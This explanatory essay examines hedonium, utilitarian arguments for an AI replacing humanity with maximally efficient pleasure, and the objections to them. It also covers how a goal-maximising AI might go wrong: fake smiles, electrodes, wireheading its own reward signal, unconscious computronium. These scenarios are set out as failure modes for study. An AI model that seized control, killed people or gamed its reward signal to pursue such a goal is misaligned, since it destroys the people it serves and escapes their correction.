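In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how an AI with pleasure as its final goal might produce it efficiently. The AI could build computronium and use it to run euphoric digital minds, leaving out every faculty that pleasure doesn't need. It might simulate only the brain's reward circuits, omitting memory, perception, language and planning. It might also simulate those circuits roughly, without the details of individual neurons.

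Two of his other examples save work by avoiding repetition. The AI can store the answer to a repeated calculation in a lookup table instead of computing it again. It can also run the parts that many minds have in common only once. If each of 1,000 minds needs 100 units of computing, and 95 of those units are identical in every mind, running the minds separately takes 100,000 units. Running the common part once reduces the total to 95 + 5 × 1,000 = 5,095 units, about a twentieth as much. Someone would have to decide whether the result still contained 1,000 pleasures.

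In Bostrom's example, the AI uses any shortcut that preserves pleasure as the AI itself defines it. That definition might be wrong, in which case the finished product might feel nothing.

Ned Beauman's 2023 novel *Venomous Lumpsucker* contains a biological version of hedonium, which *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025) discusses. A character breeds gnats called yayflies. The larvae feed on kelp for several days, and the adults come out of their cocoons already pregnant and without mouths. They cannot look for food or avoid predators, because their designer has used that part of the brain for pleasure instead. They spend a few hours flying towards the horizon in ecstasy, then die.

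The post compares yayflies with people using deliberately cautious figures. For the resources that keep one person alive, a breeder can produce 100 million yayflies a day. There is one chance in 1,000 that they feel anything. If they do, each gets a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime of 100,000 days. The expected pleasure, in human lifetimes, is:

(1/1,000) × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × (1/1,000,000) = 10,000

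The post mistakenly gives the result as 1,000, but with either figure the yayflies have far more pleasure in total than a human of the same weight. Their advantage comes from their small size, since 100 million of them weigh about as much as one large human. The calculation doesn't assume that they are ecstatic. A millionth of 100,000 days is 2.4 hours, so it credits a yayfly with about as much pleasure in its few hours as an ordinary person gets in the same time.

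Hedonium would be even less able than a yayfly to look after itself. The philosopher David Pearce thinks that intelligence requires feelings that vary with circumstances. His *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) contrasts uniform bliss with lives animated by "gradients of bliss", in which even the low points are better than the best moments people have now. A mind with such gradients would feel slightly worse when something went wrong, and so would have a reason to fix it. A mind in constant bliss would feel the same whether its power supply was working or about to fail. An AI that made hedonium would therefore also need machines to maintain and defend it, and the energy they used would reduce the total pleasure.

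### Whether it would be intense

The most efficient pleasure need not be the strongest, as Knutsson and Vinding both point out, although people tend to imagine hedonium as ecstasy beyond anything a human could feel. Knutsson describes how the same energy could produce either a single intense experience or many weaker ones side by side. A hedonistic utilitarian cares only about the total pleasure, and nobody knows which method would produce more.

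The economist Philip Trammell argued in *The potatium shockwave* (2019) that robots trying to maximise total welfare could well create many mediocre experiences, because the resources an experience requires rise faster than its intensity.

Suppose running a mind takes 1 unit of resources plus the square of the intensity of its pleasure. With 1,000 units, an AI could run 500 minds at intensity 1, for a total of 500 units of pleasure, or about ten minds at intensity 10, for a total of about 99. Very faint pleasures are also wasteful, because each mind uses the fixed 1 unit but produces little pleasure. The table shows how the pleasure per unit of resources depends on the rule for resource use, where x is the intensity.

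| Intensity | Cost 1 + x² | Cost 100 + x² | Cost 1 + x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If running a mind takes a fixed amount of resources plus the square of its pleasure's intensity, the intensity that produces the most total pleasure is the square root of the fixed amount. It is 1 if the fixed amount is 1 unit, and 10 if it is 100. Removing memory and language, as in Bostrom's shortcuts, lowers the fixed amount, so the AI can run more minds, and the best intensity for each one falls. If the fixed amount fell from 1 to 0.01, the best intensity would fall from 1 to 0.1, but the AI would get ten times as much total pleasure from the same resources.

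Trammell adds that a time limit would push the intensity up again, because expansion into space has diminishing returns. Suppose a robot can either raise a planet it already controls from intensity 1 to intensity 2, using 4 − 1, or 3, units of resources, or travel to a new planet and bring it to intensity 1, using 1 unit plus whatever the journey takes. Either choice adds one unit of pleasure. Travelling is more efficient while a journey takes 1 unit, but improving the current planet is more efficient once the nearby planets are full and a journey takes 5. The supply of new places is limited in any case, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

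All this depends on the resources needed rising faster than intensity. In the last column of the table, they rise only in proportion to intensity, and stronger pleasure is always better. One of Beauman's characters makes a more extreme assumption when he suggests simulating a yayfly on a computer and multiplying the variable for its pleasure by 10^48. A computer can store a number that large in about 160 bits. If writing a larger number into the program made the feeling stronger, more intense pleasure would take almost no extra resources, and designers could make hedonium as intense as they liked.

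It seems more likely that a stronger feeling requires more activity of some kind, as a louder sound requires more energy. But no one has measured how the energy a brain uses for pleasure varies with the pleasure's strength, let alone the equivalent for a computer. Trammell's argument shows that mild hedonium is quite possible, and the usual picture of supreme bliss has no better support. The same reasoning applies to dolorium, though H and D could be equal even if the intensities of the pleasure and pain differed. If a pleasure of intensity 1 required 2 units of energy and a pain of intensity 10 required 20, both would yield 0.5 per unit, but the pain would be ten times as strong.

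### Pleasure and happy lives

Until now, anyone who wanted more pleasure in the world has had to improve the lives of people or animals, because nothing else feels pleasure. If someone could manufacture pleasure separately from such lives, "as much well-being as possible" and "as many happy lives as possible" would become different goals. Writers on the distant future often use the two phrases interchangeably.

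An athlete might train for 20 years and then feel a minute of triumph at winning a race. An AI whose goal was to produce such pleasure could simulate the whole career, or it could use the same amount of computing to simulate that minute about 10.5 million times, the number of minutes in 20 years. The career would contain other pleasures, but they would have to be almost as good as the triumph, on average, for the career to produce nearly as much pleasure as the loop. The simulated winner in the loop would never experience the training, the race or anything after the minute of triumph.

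Keeping track of other people also takes computing power. Suppose a simulated mind needs 1 unit to run, plus 0.01 for each other mind it has to keep track of. In a community of 1,000, each mind needs nearly 11 units. An AI that maximised pleasure would create the community only if company made each mind about 11 times as happy. Otherwise it would fill its computers with contented minds that had no company. It would keep friendship, learning and memory only where they produced more pleasure than the same computing power could produce without them.

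It would be surprising if the most efficient source of pleasure resembled a human being, because evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, not for producing pleasure. But perhaps only a being that remembers its past, forms plans and has beliefs about itself can feel pleasure. In that case, even the most efficient source of pleasure would have something like a life.

If you hold this hope and would be disappointed to learn that a looped minute was the most efficient source of pleasure, you care about something besides the amount of pleasure. A utilitarian could respond by counting pleasure only when it occurs within a life. This restriction would rule out the loop, but the utilitarian would then have to explain why the life matters, probably by appealing to something other than pleasure, such as knowledge or love. The restriction might also exclude the pleasures of simple animals,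 which most utilitarians want to count.

A stricter utilitarian can accept the loop and say that our attachment to lives is a habit from a time when pleasure came in no other form. Pearce thinks the loss of self is one reason utilitronium appeals to almost no one. He observes that people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long, or regret losing their sense of identity during it. That is some evidence that bliss without a self can be very good for whoever feels it. But the people in his example go back to their lives afterwards, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that they would want such a moment to replace everything else.

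## Whether utilitarianism calls for replacing humanity

If people asked an AI to make humanity happy and it replaced them with hedonium, it would have failed by their standard. A total hedonistic utilitarian might call it a success. On this view, the best outcome has the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain, whoever feels it, and a planet of contented people could not compete with a universe of hedonium. The argument has five premises:

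1. Pleasure is the only thing that is good in itself, and pain the only thing that is bad in itself.
2. The right act is the one that leads to the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain.
3. It makes no difference who feels the pleasure or the pain.
4. Artificial minds can feel pleasure, and can produce more of it than people do from the same resources.
5. It is right to kill people and replace them if this raises the sum.

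An AI able to convert the universe into hedonium should therefore do so, and should use the matter and energy that people need.

For a utilitarian, the premise about killing adds nothing, because a death is bad only if it causes pain or prevents pleasure. Suppose eight billion people each have 40 happy years left, and each year counts as one unit of pleasure. Their future is worth 320 billion units. If hedonium made from the same resources would produce just one more unit, then on this view the AI should kill everyone painlessly and make the hedonium.

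Philosophers of mind dispute whether a computer could feel anything. But many people would reject the conclusion even if it could, so they must disagree with one of the other premises.

### Whether pleasure is all that matters

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone could float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and believe she was writing a great novel. Nozick thought we would refuse to spend our lives in it because we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. If he is right, we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

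A hedonist can reply that we are simply attached to the lives we have. Suppose the novelist learns that she has been in the tank all along and can now leave for a real life she doesn't remember. She might well hesitate, although someone who cared greatly about reality should be eager to go. The reply weakens Nozick's example but doesn't defeat it, because she could be attached to her familiar life and still mind that her readers don't exist.

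Rejecting hedonism may not rule out replacing humanity, however. Suppose human civilisation contains a million units of knowledge, love and beauty, and hedonism's critics count these alongside pleasure. Hedonium with two million units of pleasure would still be worth more. To avoid this result, the critics have to cap the value of pleasure or hold that no amount of it can make up for losing the other goods.

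Artificial minds might also have more of the other goods. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that such minds could know more than any human, have more and deeper friendships, and begin life with a perfect motivation to do what is right. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) describes a theory that values beauty and courage as well as well-being. It could still favour eliminating the world if the replacement had more beauty and well-being, and if bringing it about was consistent with a courageous character. Nozick's example is therefore a better argument against plain hedonium than against replacing humanity with minds that have these other goods too.

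### Whether the sum is what counts

Adding up pleasure and pain implies that enough pleasure can make up for any pain. In an essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Magnus Vinding objects that it would then be right to torture some beings for the pleasure of others. Utilitarians often answer that nobody should do this in practice, but Vinding points out that the theory still approves of it in principle. He also thinks pain calls for action in a way that missing pleasure does not. If nobody makes hedonium, no one is deprived of the bliss.

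Another response is *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One version scores each life by the square root of its well-being, so a human life with 100 units scores 10. But if the same resources support ten artificial minds with 10,000 units each, each mind scores 100 and together they score 1,000. Replacement still scores higher because the discount applies within each life and there is no limit on the number of lives.

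One could instead apply the square root to the total well-being of each *kind* of being. If artificial minds are 1,000 times as efficient as people, the best division then gives people about 0.1 per cent of all resources. Using the logarithm instead of the square root gives people half. Humanity survives under either rule, but its share depends on how beings are sorted into kinds. Under the square-root rule, dividing the artificial minds into a million equally efficient kinds would cut the human share about a millionfold.

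The total value of pleasure could also have a ceiling. In that case, after enough galaxies had become hedonium, converting one more would add almost no value, and a modest reason to spare people would outweigh it. But if distant galaxies already contained enormous amounts of pleasure, this view would imply that the happiness of everyone on Earth also adds almost no value.

### Whether it matters who benefits

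On a *person-affecting* view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Human extinction would be worse for eight billion people, while nobody would be worse off if hedonium were never made. The view therefore rejects the premise that it makes no difference who feels the pleasure.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a serious difficulty for person-affecting views. Suppose a country can either deplete its natural resources or conserve them, and its choice affects who meets whom and therefore which children are born. Two centuries later, people born under conservation would have lives worth 80 units each, while the different people born under depletion would have lives worth 20. Depletion seems clearly worse. Yet it isn't worse for the people with 20 units, because they would not otherwise have existed. A weaker person-affecting view can condemn depletion by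 treating harm to particular people as one consideration among several, but then enough new pleasure might outweigh that harm.

Person-affecting views also favour humans less clearly once artificial minds exist. As Shulman and Bostrom note, a digital mind with more hardware could run faster and perhaps experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Giving it the hardware would benefit somebody who already existed. People who hold such a view and want to protect humanity therefore have a reason to be careful about which minds they create.

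### Whether anyone may kill for a better world

Someone could accept that a universe of hedonium would be the best outcome and still think it would be wrong for an AI to kill people to bring it about. Most of us think it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and give her organs to five others, even though more people would live. If people have a right not to be killed, it would also be wrong for the AI to kill them to make hedonium.

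That right does not prevent the AI from converting galaxies where nobody lives, or rule out a peaceful replacement, such as one where people choose to have no children. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Knutsson quotes, has written warmly about humans giving way to wiser and happier successors. He imagines a starry sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot. Knutsson adds that, as far as he knows, Tännsjö has never defended killing people to achieve this.

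*How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a case in which nearly all humans have become utilitarians and choose to be replaced by happier beings. One participant thought overruling their choice would be worse than accepting it. Consent removes much of the horror of replacement, but an AI that acted before everyone agreed would be acting without that consent.

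### Those who welcome the conclusion

*Hedonium is AI alignment*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people should build AI to fill the universe with hedonium. It measures happiness by *valence*, a number that is higher the more you would want to relive a moment of your life. One possible result is a universe full of devices that simulate an enlightened monk at the peak of bliss.

This gives an appealing answer to the charge that hedonium is a crude pleasure drug, since the pleasure is whatever people would most want to experience. But an AI can't add up the value of moments from a ranking alone. If you prefer a wedding to a picnic and a picnic to a bus ride, you might score them 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1. Two picnics are worth more than a wedding under the first scoring and far less under the second.

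Pearce is not a classical utilitarian, but he presents the utilitarian case sympathetically. He wonders whether it is so outrageous to see the history of life on Earth as a stepping stone to supreme bliss, if nobody in that state would want it to stop.

Pearce thinks classical utilitarians are committed to a *utilitronium shockwave*, in which self-copying probes spread through space at close to the speed of light and turn everything they reach into utilitronium. He argues that if the shockwave is feasible, they have a duty to work towards it now, even if it is thousands of years away, because they count a pleasure equally whenever it occurs. For the foreseeable future, however, he thinks even strict classical utilitarians must aim for intelligent, happy lives.

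Pearce himself is a *negative utilitarian*, who holds that the only moral aim is to reduce suffering, so morality requires nothing more once suffering is gone. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview about his 1995 manifesto of the same name, he says that this view would not oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation to make room for utilitronium.

Pearce's position has a gap, though. In the same interview, he accepts the label "lexical" negative utilitarian, which he explains as someone who uses happiness as a tie-breaker between outcomes with equal suffering. If a superintelligence could painlessly convert a civilisation that would never suffer again, suffering would be zero either way, so the tie-breaker would favour conversion. To avoid endorsing the shockwave, Pearce would have to give up the tie-breaker or show that conversion must cause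 some suffering.

He also opposes keeping humanity as it is now. When the interviewer asks whether human-like minds have a place in the future, he says they don't and that "archaic humans" should be "reprogrammed or retired". He wants genetic engineering to produce descendants whose experience never falls below bliss.

### The benevolent world-exploder

Negative utilitarianism faces a famous objection of its own. Karl Popper had proposed that people should aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so if reducing suffering is the only aim, the ruler has a duty to use the weapon. Smart thought that using it would be plainly wicked.

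Smart admitted that the example did not quite refute Popper, who had also proposed that people should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny. A ruler who blew up the world might be breaking both rules. Smart answered that the rules can be justified by their results. Tyranny, for instance, leads to misery in the long run, but that reason doesn't apply to a ruler deciding whether to end the world, because no one would be left to suffer.

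Negative utilitarians have practical replies. BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument*, which Pearce wrote in 2005, says that planning to end all life would cause distress, and that a plot certain to fail would only add to the world's suffering. Knutsson mentions that if only humans died, more wild animals might suffer, with nobody to help them. These replies may explain why a negative utilitarian today should not plot mass murder, but they don't apply to Smart's ruler, whose weapon is painless and certain to work.

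A strict negative utilitarian would have to prefer painlessly destroying a paradise even if the only suffering left in it were one person someday pricking a finger. Pearce acknowledges that nearly everyone would regard this as a refutation of the theory. He adds that classical utilitarians face a similar case. If the world's pleasure and pain balanced exactly, one more pinprick would make the total negative, and painless destruction would be the better choice.

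A classical utilitarian might also want to end the world to prevent suffering. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, imagines an AI that adopts hedonistic utilitarianism and then discovers that every being capable of feeling suffers more than it enjoys. The AI would try to exterminate all such beings, because an empty universe would score zero, the best available score. Most people say they are happy on the whole, but Haggstrom thinks evolution might have deluded them.

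### Do traditional utilitarians have the same problem?

Knutsson argues that philosophers who reject negative utilitarianism because of Smart's example should be equally worried about traditional utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of well-being. In his *Suboptimal Earth* case, someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total well-being would be slightly greater. In *Suboptimal Paradise*, the replacements again have slightly greater total well-being, but the people killed had lived without any suffering. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing is right in both cases. Dale Jamieson described a replacement argument of this kind in 1984. Knutsson found that academics had barely mentioned it since, while they kept citing the similar argument against negative utilitarianism.

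A traditional utilitarian could reply that at least her theory calls for killing everyone only if something better would replace them. Knutsson answers that in some cases, only the traditional theory calls for killing. Suppose humanity's future contains 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, while its replacement would contain 1,000 of happiness and 300 of suffering. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 80 to 700, so a traditional utilitarian should replace humanity, but a negative utilitarian should not, because suffering would rise from 20 to 300.

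Knutsson also thinks people find it easier to excuse killing that prevents harm than killing that creates benefits. We put down injured animals to end their pain, and we accept that a police officer may shoot someone about to commit murder. Hardly anyone thinks it right to kill a person so that a happier one can take her place. This is a good point about ordinary cases, but Smart's ruler would kill billions of people who want to live, most of whom do not think their suffering makes life a harm.

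Knutsson holds something like the Epicurean view that no experience is better than neutral, which would make hedonium worthless. When he examines his own greatest successes, he finds that he felt mainly relief. Many people would disagree with his view, based on their own experience.

Utilitarians have two further ways to avoid the conclusion. One is to argue that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. A bungled attempt to create a utilitarian AI, for example, might prevent vast amounts of happiness or cause vast suffering, so a careful and peaceful approach would probably be better. This reply is sensible for humans with limited power and knowledge, but much weaker for a superintelligence that has already taken control and can predict the results accurately.

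One utilitarian response is to follow ordinary moral rules, such as a rule against murder, because people who do so usually bring about better results than people who calculate the results of each act. Knutsson objects that under utilitarianism, killing would still be right whenever it had the best results, whatever rules the killer had adopted. The rules that work best could also differ from one agent to another. People need simple rules partly because they calculate badly and favour themselves, so an AI without those faults would need such rules less.

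Knutsson claims only that the two theories are about equally vulnerable, and his cases make that plausible. They don't show that either theory is false, since a utilitarian can accept the implications. But anyone who accepts utilitarianism's implication in Suboptimal Earth can't dismiss negative utilitarianism in the usual way.

### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

Nozick also invented the *utility monster*, a creature that gains far more well-being from any sacrifice than its victims lose. If a loaf of bread would give a hungry family 10 units of well-being and the monster 1,000, a utilitarian should give it to the monster. The same reasoning applies to every other loaf, and eventually to sacrificing the family itself. Nozick considered this an objection to utilitarianism.

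Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times better than the best human life. He pointed out that a very large population, which we can imagine, could have the same effect.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could make the problem real. They replace "utility monster", which they consider insulting, with *super-beneficiary*, a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They distinguish this from a *super-patient*, whose interests count for more than a human's because it has a higher moral status. A super-beneficiary needs no special status, because it can get much more well-being from the same resources.

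A digital mind might get more well-being than a person from the same resources in several ways. It could need much less energy to stay alive. If the energy that supports a person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A designer could also leave out boredom, which limits how long people can enjoy anything. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, the designer could create a mind whose only desire is already satisfied, such as the desire that at least 14 stars exist.

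*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the claims of one extraordinary individual with those of a large group of ordinary ones. Running a mind 1,000 times faster gives it 1,000 years of experience in one year, but takes about 1,000 times as much hardware, which could instead run 1,000 minds at normal speed. A total utilitarian has no reason to prefer either option. Someone who compares people's claims one at a time might feel bound to help the single fast mind but not to give up everything for 1,000 normal-speed ones.

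This problem also arises for people who reject utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if nobody violates anyone's rights, digital minds could have stronger claims than humans to public money or natural resources. A welfare system that gives most to those who would benefit most might give almost everything to digital minds.

### Leaving a galaxy for people

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed a proposal to give an AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right. He worried that if hedonistic utilitarianism is correct, the AI would kill everyone to make hedonium. He suggested converting almost the whole accessible universe but setting aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for humans, animals and their descendants. People could flourish there for billions of years. About 100 billion other galaxies would be left for hedonium, so the preserve would reduce the possible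 pleasure by roughly one part in 100 billion.

Pearce has suggested something similar, with an island or archipelago of happy minds in a universe of utilitronium. He calls it theoretically inelegant but practical. He thinks most people who dislike utilitronium would not care what happened to rocks far outside their own world, just as they would not mind if someone converted a rock on the far side of the Moon.

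The compromise works because the two sides want different things. Suppose hedonists and people who want to preserve humanity each have a 50 per cent chance of controlling the first superintelligence, and whoever controls it takes everything. The hedonists then get half of the universe on average, and humanity has an even chance of survival. If both sides agree beforehand to spare the Milky Way and convert the rest, the hedonists are sure to get nearly all of the universe and humanity is sure to survive.

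A participant in the forum discussion of replacement objects to Suboptimal Earth. He says he isn't a utilitarian, but thinks utilitarians themselves should make binding commitments not to harm everyone else, because they would gain more from cooperation than from conflict. Knutsson replies that a dictator powerful enough to ignore everyone would have little to gain from such a commitment. The participant answers that this is a reason for other people to keep anyone from gaining that much power. With a superintelligence, they would have to do so before it became too strong to stop.

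Compromise also appeals to people who aren't sure which moral view is right. The encyclopedia entry *Super-beneficiaries* mentions hedging against moral error as a reason not to give such beings everything. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving them 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. The table gives illustrative scores for Bostrom's preserve, from 0 (worst outcome) to 1 (best).

| Outcome | Score if hedonistic utilitarianism is right | Score if preserving humanity matters most |
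|---|---|---|
| Hedonium everywhere | 1 | 0 |
| Hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way | 0.99999999999 | 0.9 |
| No hedonium | about 0 | 1 |

Someone who gives utilitarianism a 20 per cent chance of being right can weight the scores accordingly. The preserve then scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, compared with 0.8 for making no hedonium and 0.2 for making it everywhere. If she gave utilitarianism less than about a 9 per cent chance, she would choose no hedonium. She would convert the Milky Way as well only if she put the chance that utilitarianism is wrong below about one in 90 billion. The forum participant had this kind of certainty in mind when he called it "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident" not to spare even one galaxy.

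But this calculation assumes that each view's best outcome is equally important. A utilitarian could object that far more is at stake if her view is right. Haggstrom imagines that the Milky Way could support 10^24 flourishing beings as a preserve, or 10^45 even happier ones as hedonium. If both views count beings, a one in a billion chance that utilitarianism is right is worth 10^36 beings, a trillion times as many as the preserve would hold. Uncertainty then favours converting everything. Philosophers have no agreed method for comparing what is at stake under different moral theories.

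Haggstrom also disputes that sparing one galaxy sacrifices little morally. He thinks the hedonium elsewhere is irrelevant because the choice affects only the Milky Way, just as a murderer can't excuse himself by saying that seven billion other people are still alive. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, sacrificing 10^45 beings for the sake of 10^24 would be a far greater wrong than anything people have yet done. Bostrom concedes that someone who prefers the preserve is not putting moral permissibility above everything else, but says she can still give morality great weight. Haggstrom doubts that, though he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and doesn't know what he would do if the choice were his.

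People who think hedonium is worthless might refuse the bargain for the opposite reason, because it would waste 100 billion galaxies that could have contained art, friendship and many kinds of life. Any inhabitants of those galaxies would have even more reason to object, unless they got preserves too. Vinding, who thinks nobody is worse off when pleasure goes unmade, would see little reason to accept even a small risk of creating suffering in order to make hedonium.

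An AI that simply maximised pleasure would also refuse to leave a preserve for humanity, because it would have no doubts about its goal and converting even the last galaxy would add a little more pleasure. Developers who wanted a preserve would have to make it part of the AI's objective before the AI became powerful enough to take everything.

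## How an AI could get happiness wrong

An AI could convert every galaxy within reach and produce something that even a utilitarian who welcomes a universe of hedonium would consider worthless or horrifying. She assumes that the hedonium would contain pleasure, and about as much as the AI intended. But the AI might pursue an outward sign of happiness, fill its computers with programs that feel nothing, miscount the pleasures, combine them using a bad formula, or create pain.

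### The argument over smiles

Hibbard set out his plan for a happiness-maximising AI in a 2001 article. He wanted intelligent machines to love all humans unconditionally. Developers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more powerful machines, which would receive a reward when people were happy and a penalty when people were unhappy.

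In a mailing-list exchange with Hibbard (2003), Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy this goal with a euphoric drug, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins. By 2006, the example had changed from mannequins to molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory, since an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face. In an email that June, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the result looks foolish only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted. He argued that the AI is its code, so it doesn't read that code and hand it back if it seems mistaken.

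*Magical Categories* gives a fuller answer. A machine can easily tell that two pictures differ, but its training examples may not settle whether both count as smiles. If developers label some photographs of smiling people as smiles, and some frowns, cats and boats as other things, the rules "human smiles only" and "human smiles and molecular smileys" both fit every label. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining ways. A million labels would still leave a vast number, and the AI's choice among them depends on which kinds of rule its learning method favours.

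Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about an army neural network that seemed to learn to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, but failed in use. All the tank pictures came from cloudy days, so it had learned to recognise clouds. He never found an original source for the story and acknowledged that it might not be true.

Hibbard was right that machines would become very good at recognising faces, and modern systems can also draw convincing ones. This suggests that learning methods favour sensible rules more than we would expect from the number of possible rules. But researchers can still design images that fool a classifier, and an AI that maximised a classifier's score would be searching for such images.

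The proposal would fail even if the AI recognized human smiles perfectly. Yudkowsky pointed out that such an AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and mass-produce copies. Hibbard had suggested in 2004 that people's agreement should keep correcting the AI's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the AI would then mass-produce things that resembled programmers expressing agreement.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) eventually conceded a different mistake, which was that an AI rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley argument but considered it moot. The mistake he admitted seems more serious, since it would remain even if the AI never misjudged whether anyone was satisfied.

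### Electrodes and wireheading

In Bostrom's version of the problem, which Danaher retells in his IEET commentary, the AI's goal is to "make us smile". The AI paralyses people's facial muscles so that they grin permanently. If the programmers forbid direct interference with the muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to "make us happy", it puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres and keeps them in constant bliss.

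The people in the first two cases may be terrified despite their grins, and any utilitarian would call that a failure. The electrodes might produce real pleasure, in which case a strict hedonist could object only that hedonium would get more pleasure from the same matter.

Wireheading looks similar, but the AI takes over its own reward system. Suppose a camera counts 100 smiling people and sends the number to an AI. If the AI's objective is the number of people actually smiling, showing the camera a picture of a billion smiles achieves nothing, because the true number is still 100. If the objective is the number it receives, the AI can set that to the highest value the system can store, and nobody's face or mood has to change. A utilitarian could welcome this only if a high reward signal felt good to the AI, and a number in a computer's memory is no evidence that it does.

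### Machines that feel nothing

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which nobody is conscious. He called it "a Disneyland with no children". The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 18* explains that he was describing what economic competition might produce if conscious minds were worse at earning wages. A pleasure-maximising AI could produce the same outcome if it tried to fill the universe with bliss but had a wrong theory of which computations feel anything.

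Theories of consciousness disagree about what an AI should build to create happiness. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that the right kind of computation would be conscious on any hardware, and that significant consciousness takes significant computation and complexity. They reject integrated information theory, which allows a system to be highly conscious without any of the psychological abilities we associate with consciousness. An AI that relied on that theory might build enormous structures with no thoughts or desires, which Bostrom and Shulman's view implies would probably feel little or nothing. Heylighen thinks feeling requires a vulnerable body that has to keep itself alive. If he is right, ordinary computronium can't feel pleasure.

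People normally judge whether others feel something by how they behave, which works well enough between humans because they have similar brains and origins. It works badly for a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing about feelings and could describe joy convincingly without feeling any. Heylighen mentions that the biologist Richard Dawkins seems to have become convinced that the chatbot Claude is conscious, but Heylighen, who finds such systems just as fluent, concludes that they feel nothing. Hedonium might show no behavior to judge, because an AI that designed it for efficiency could have left out language and movement.

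An observer could examine the hardware to learn what it computes, but would still need a theory to tell whether that computation feels like anything. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that one way to choose between theories is to ask whether they help explain why people have the concept of consciousness and talk about it. This is a reasonable test for theories of human consciousness, but it gives less guidance about a mind that has no concepts and does not talk.

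An AI could fill the universe with unfeeling machines even if it recognised how uncertain it was about which machines can feel. Suppose one design is 90 per cent likely to feel pleasure and would produce one unit of it per joule if it did. Another is only 1 per cent likely to feel anything but would produce 1,000 units per joule if it did. The expected pleasure is 0.9 units per joule for the first and ten for the second. An AI that maximised expected pleasure would use the second design everywhere, despite a 99 per cent chance of producing no pleasure at all.

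The mistake could also start with people. A comment on the post *not understanding sentience is a significant x risk* describes a scenario in which people believe a certain type of AI is sentient and train powerful agents to maximise its welfare. If that belief were wrong, the agents could be extremely good at what they were trained to do without benefiting anyone.

### Counting pleasures

Suppose the AI does create a mind that feels bliss, then runs a billion exact copies. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than one. If they had only one, nobody could object to copying a brain in agony, since the copy would add no pain. Bostrom and Shulman apply the same view to software, holding that two independent runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one.

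Zuboff (1990) argued in *One Self* that if you had an exact duplicate, the same person would have both bodies and wake up in both places. If so, it is harder to say that a copy adds another person, though one person might still have twice as much pleasure. A participant in the discussion *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raised the possibility that there are two streams of experience but they aren't twice as valuable as one.

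If exact copies of a happy mind add nothing to total pleasure, an AI that uses its hardware to run a billion of them has produced only as much pleasure as one mind would. It could guard against this by making each copy trivially different, for example by showing each a slightly different shade of blue. Whether that would be enough depends on why exact copies add nothing.

The number of experiences might not be a whole number. If a computer's wires were all twice as thick as they need to be, splitting each one lengthwise, with insulation between the halves, would leave two computers doing the same thing. If two computers mean two pleasures, an AI could double the pleasure just by splitting the wires. But if it split them one at a time, it is hard to say when the second pleasure would begin. *Quantity of experience* concludes that systems with unreliable parts or intermediate degrees of parallelism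 can have a fractional number of identical experiences.

Shared hardware raises the same difficulty. In the earlier example, running the common parts of 1,000 minds only once cut the computing from 100,000 units to 5,095. If the result still contains 1,000 pleasures, the AI now produces nearly 20 times as much pleasure per unit of computing. But if the amount of pleasure depends on the amount of computing done, the result contains only about 51 pleasures, and the AI is no more efficient than before.

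AI companies already face a version of this question, because one set of model parameters can serve many conversations at once. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, asks whether 17 instances of Claude are one agent or 17. It also points out that a copy of an AI can include just the parameters, or also its instructions and the conversation so far.

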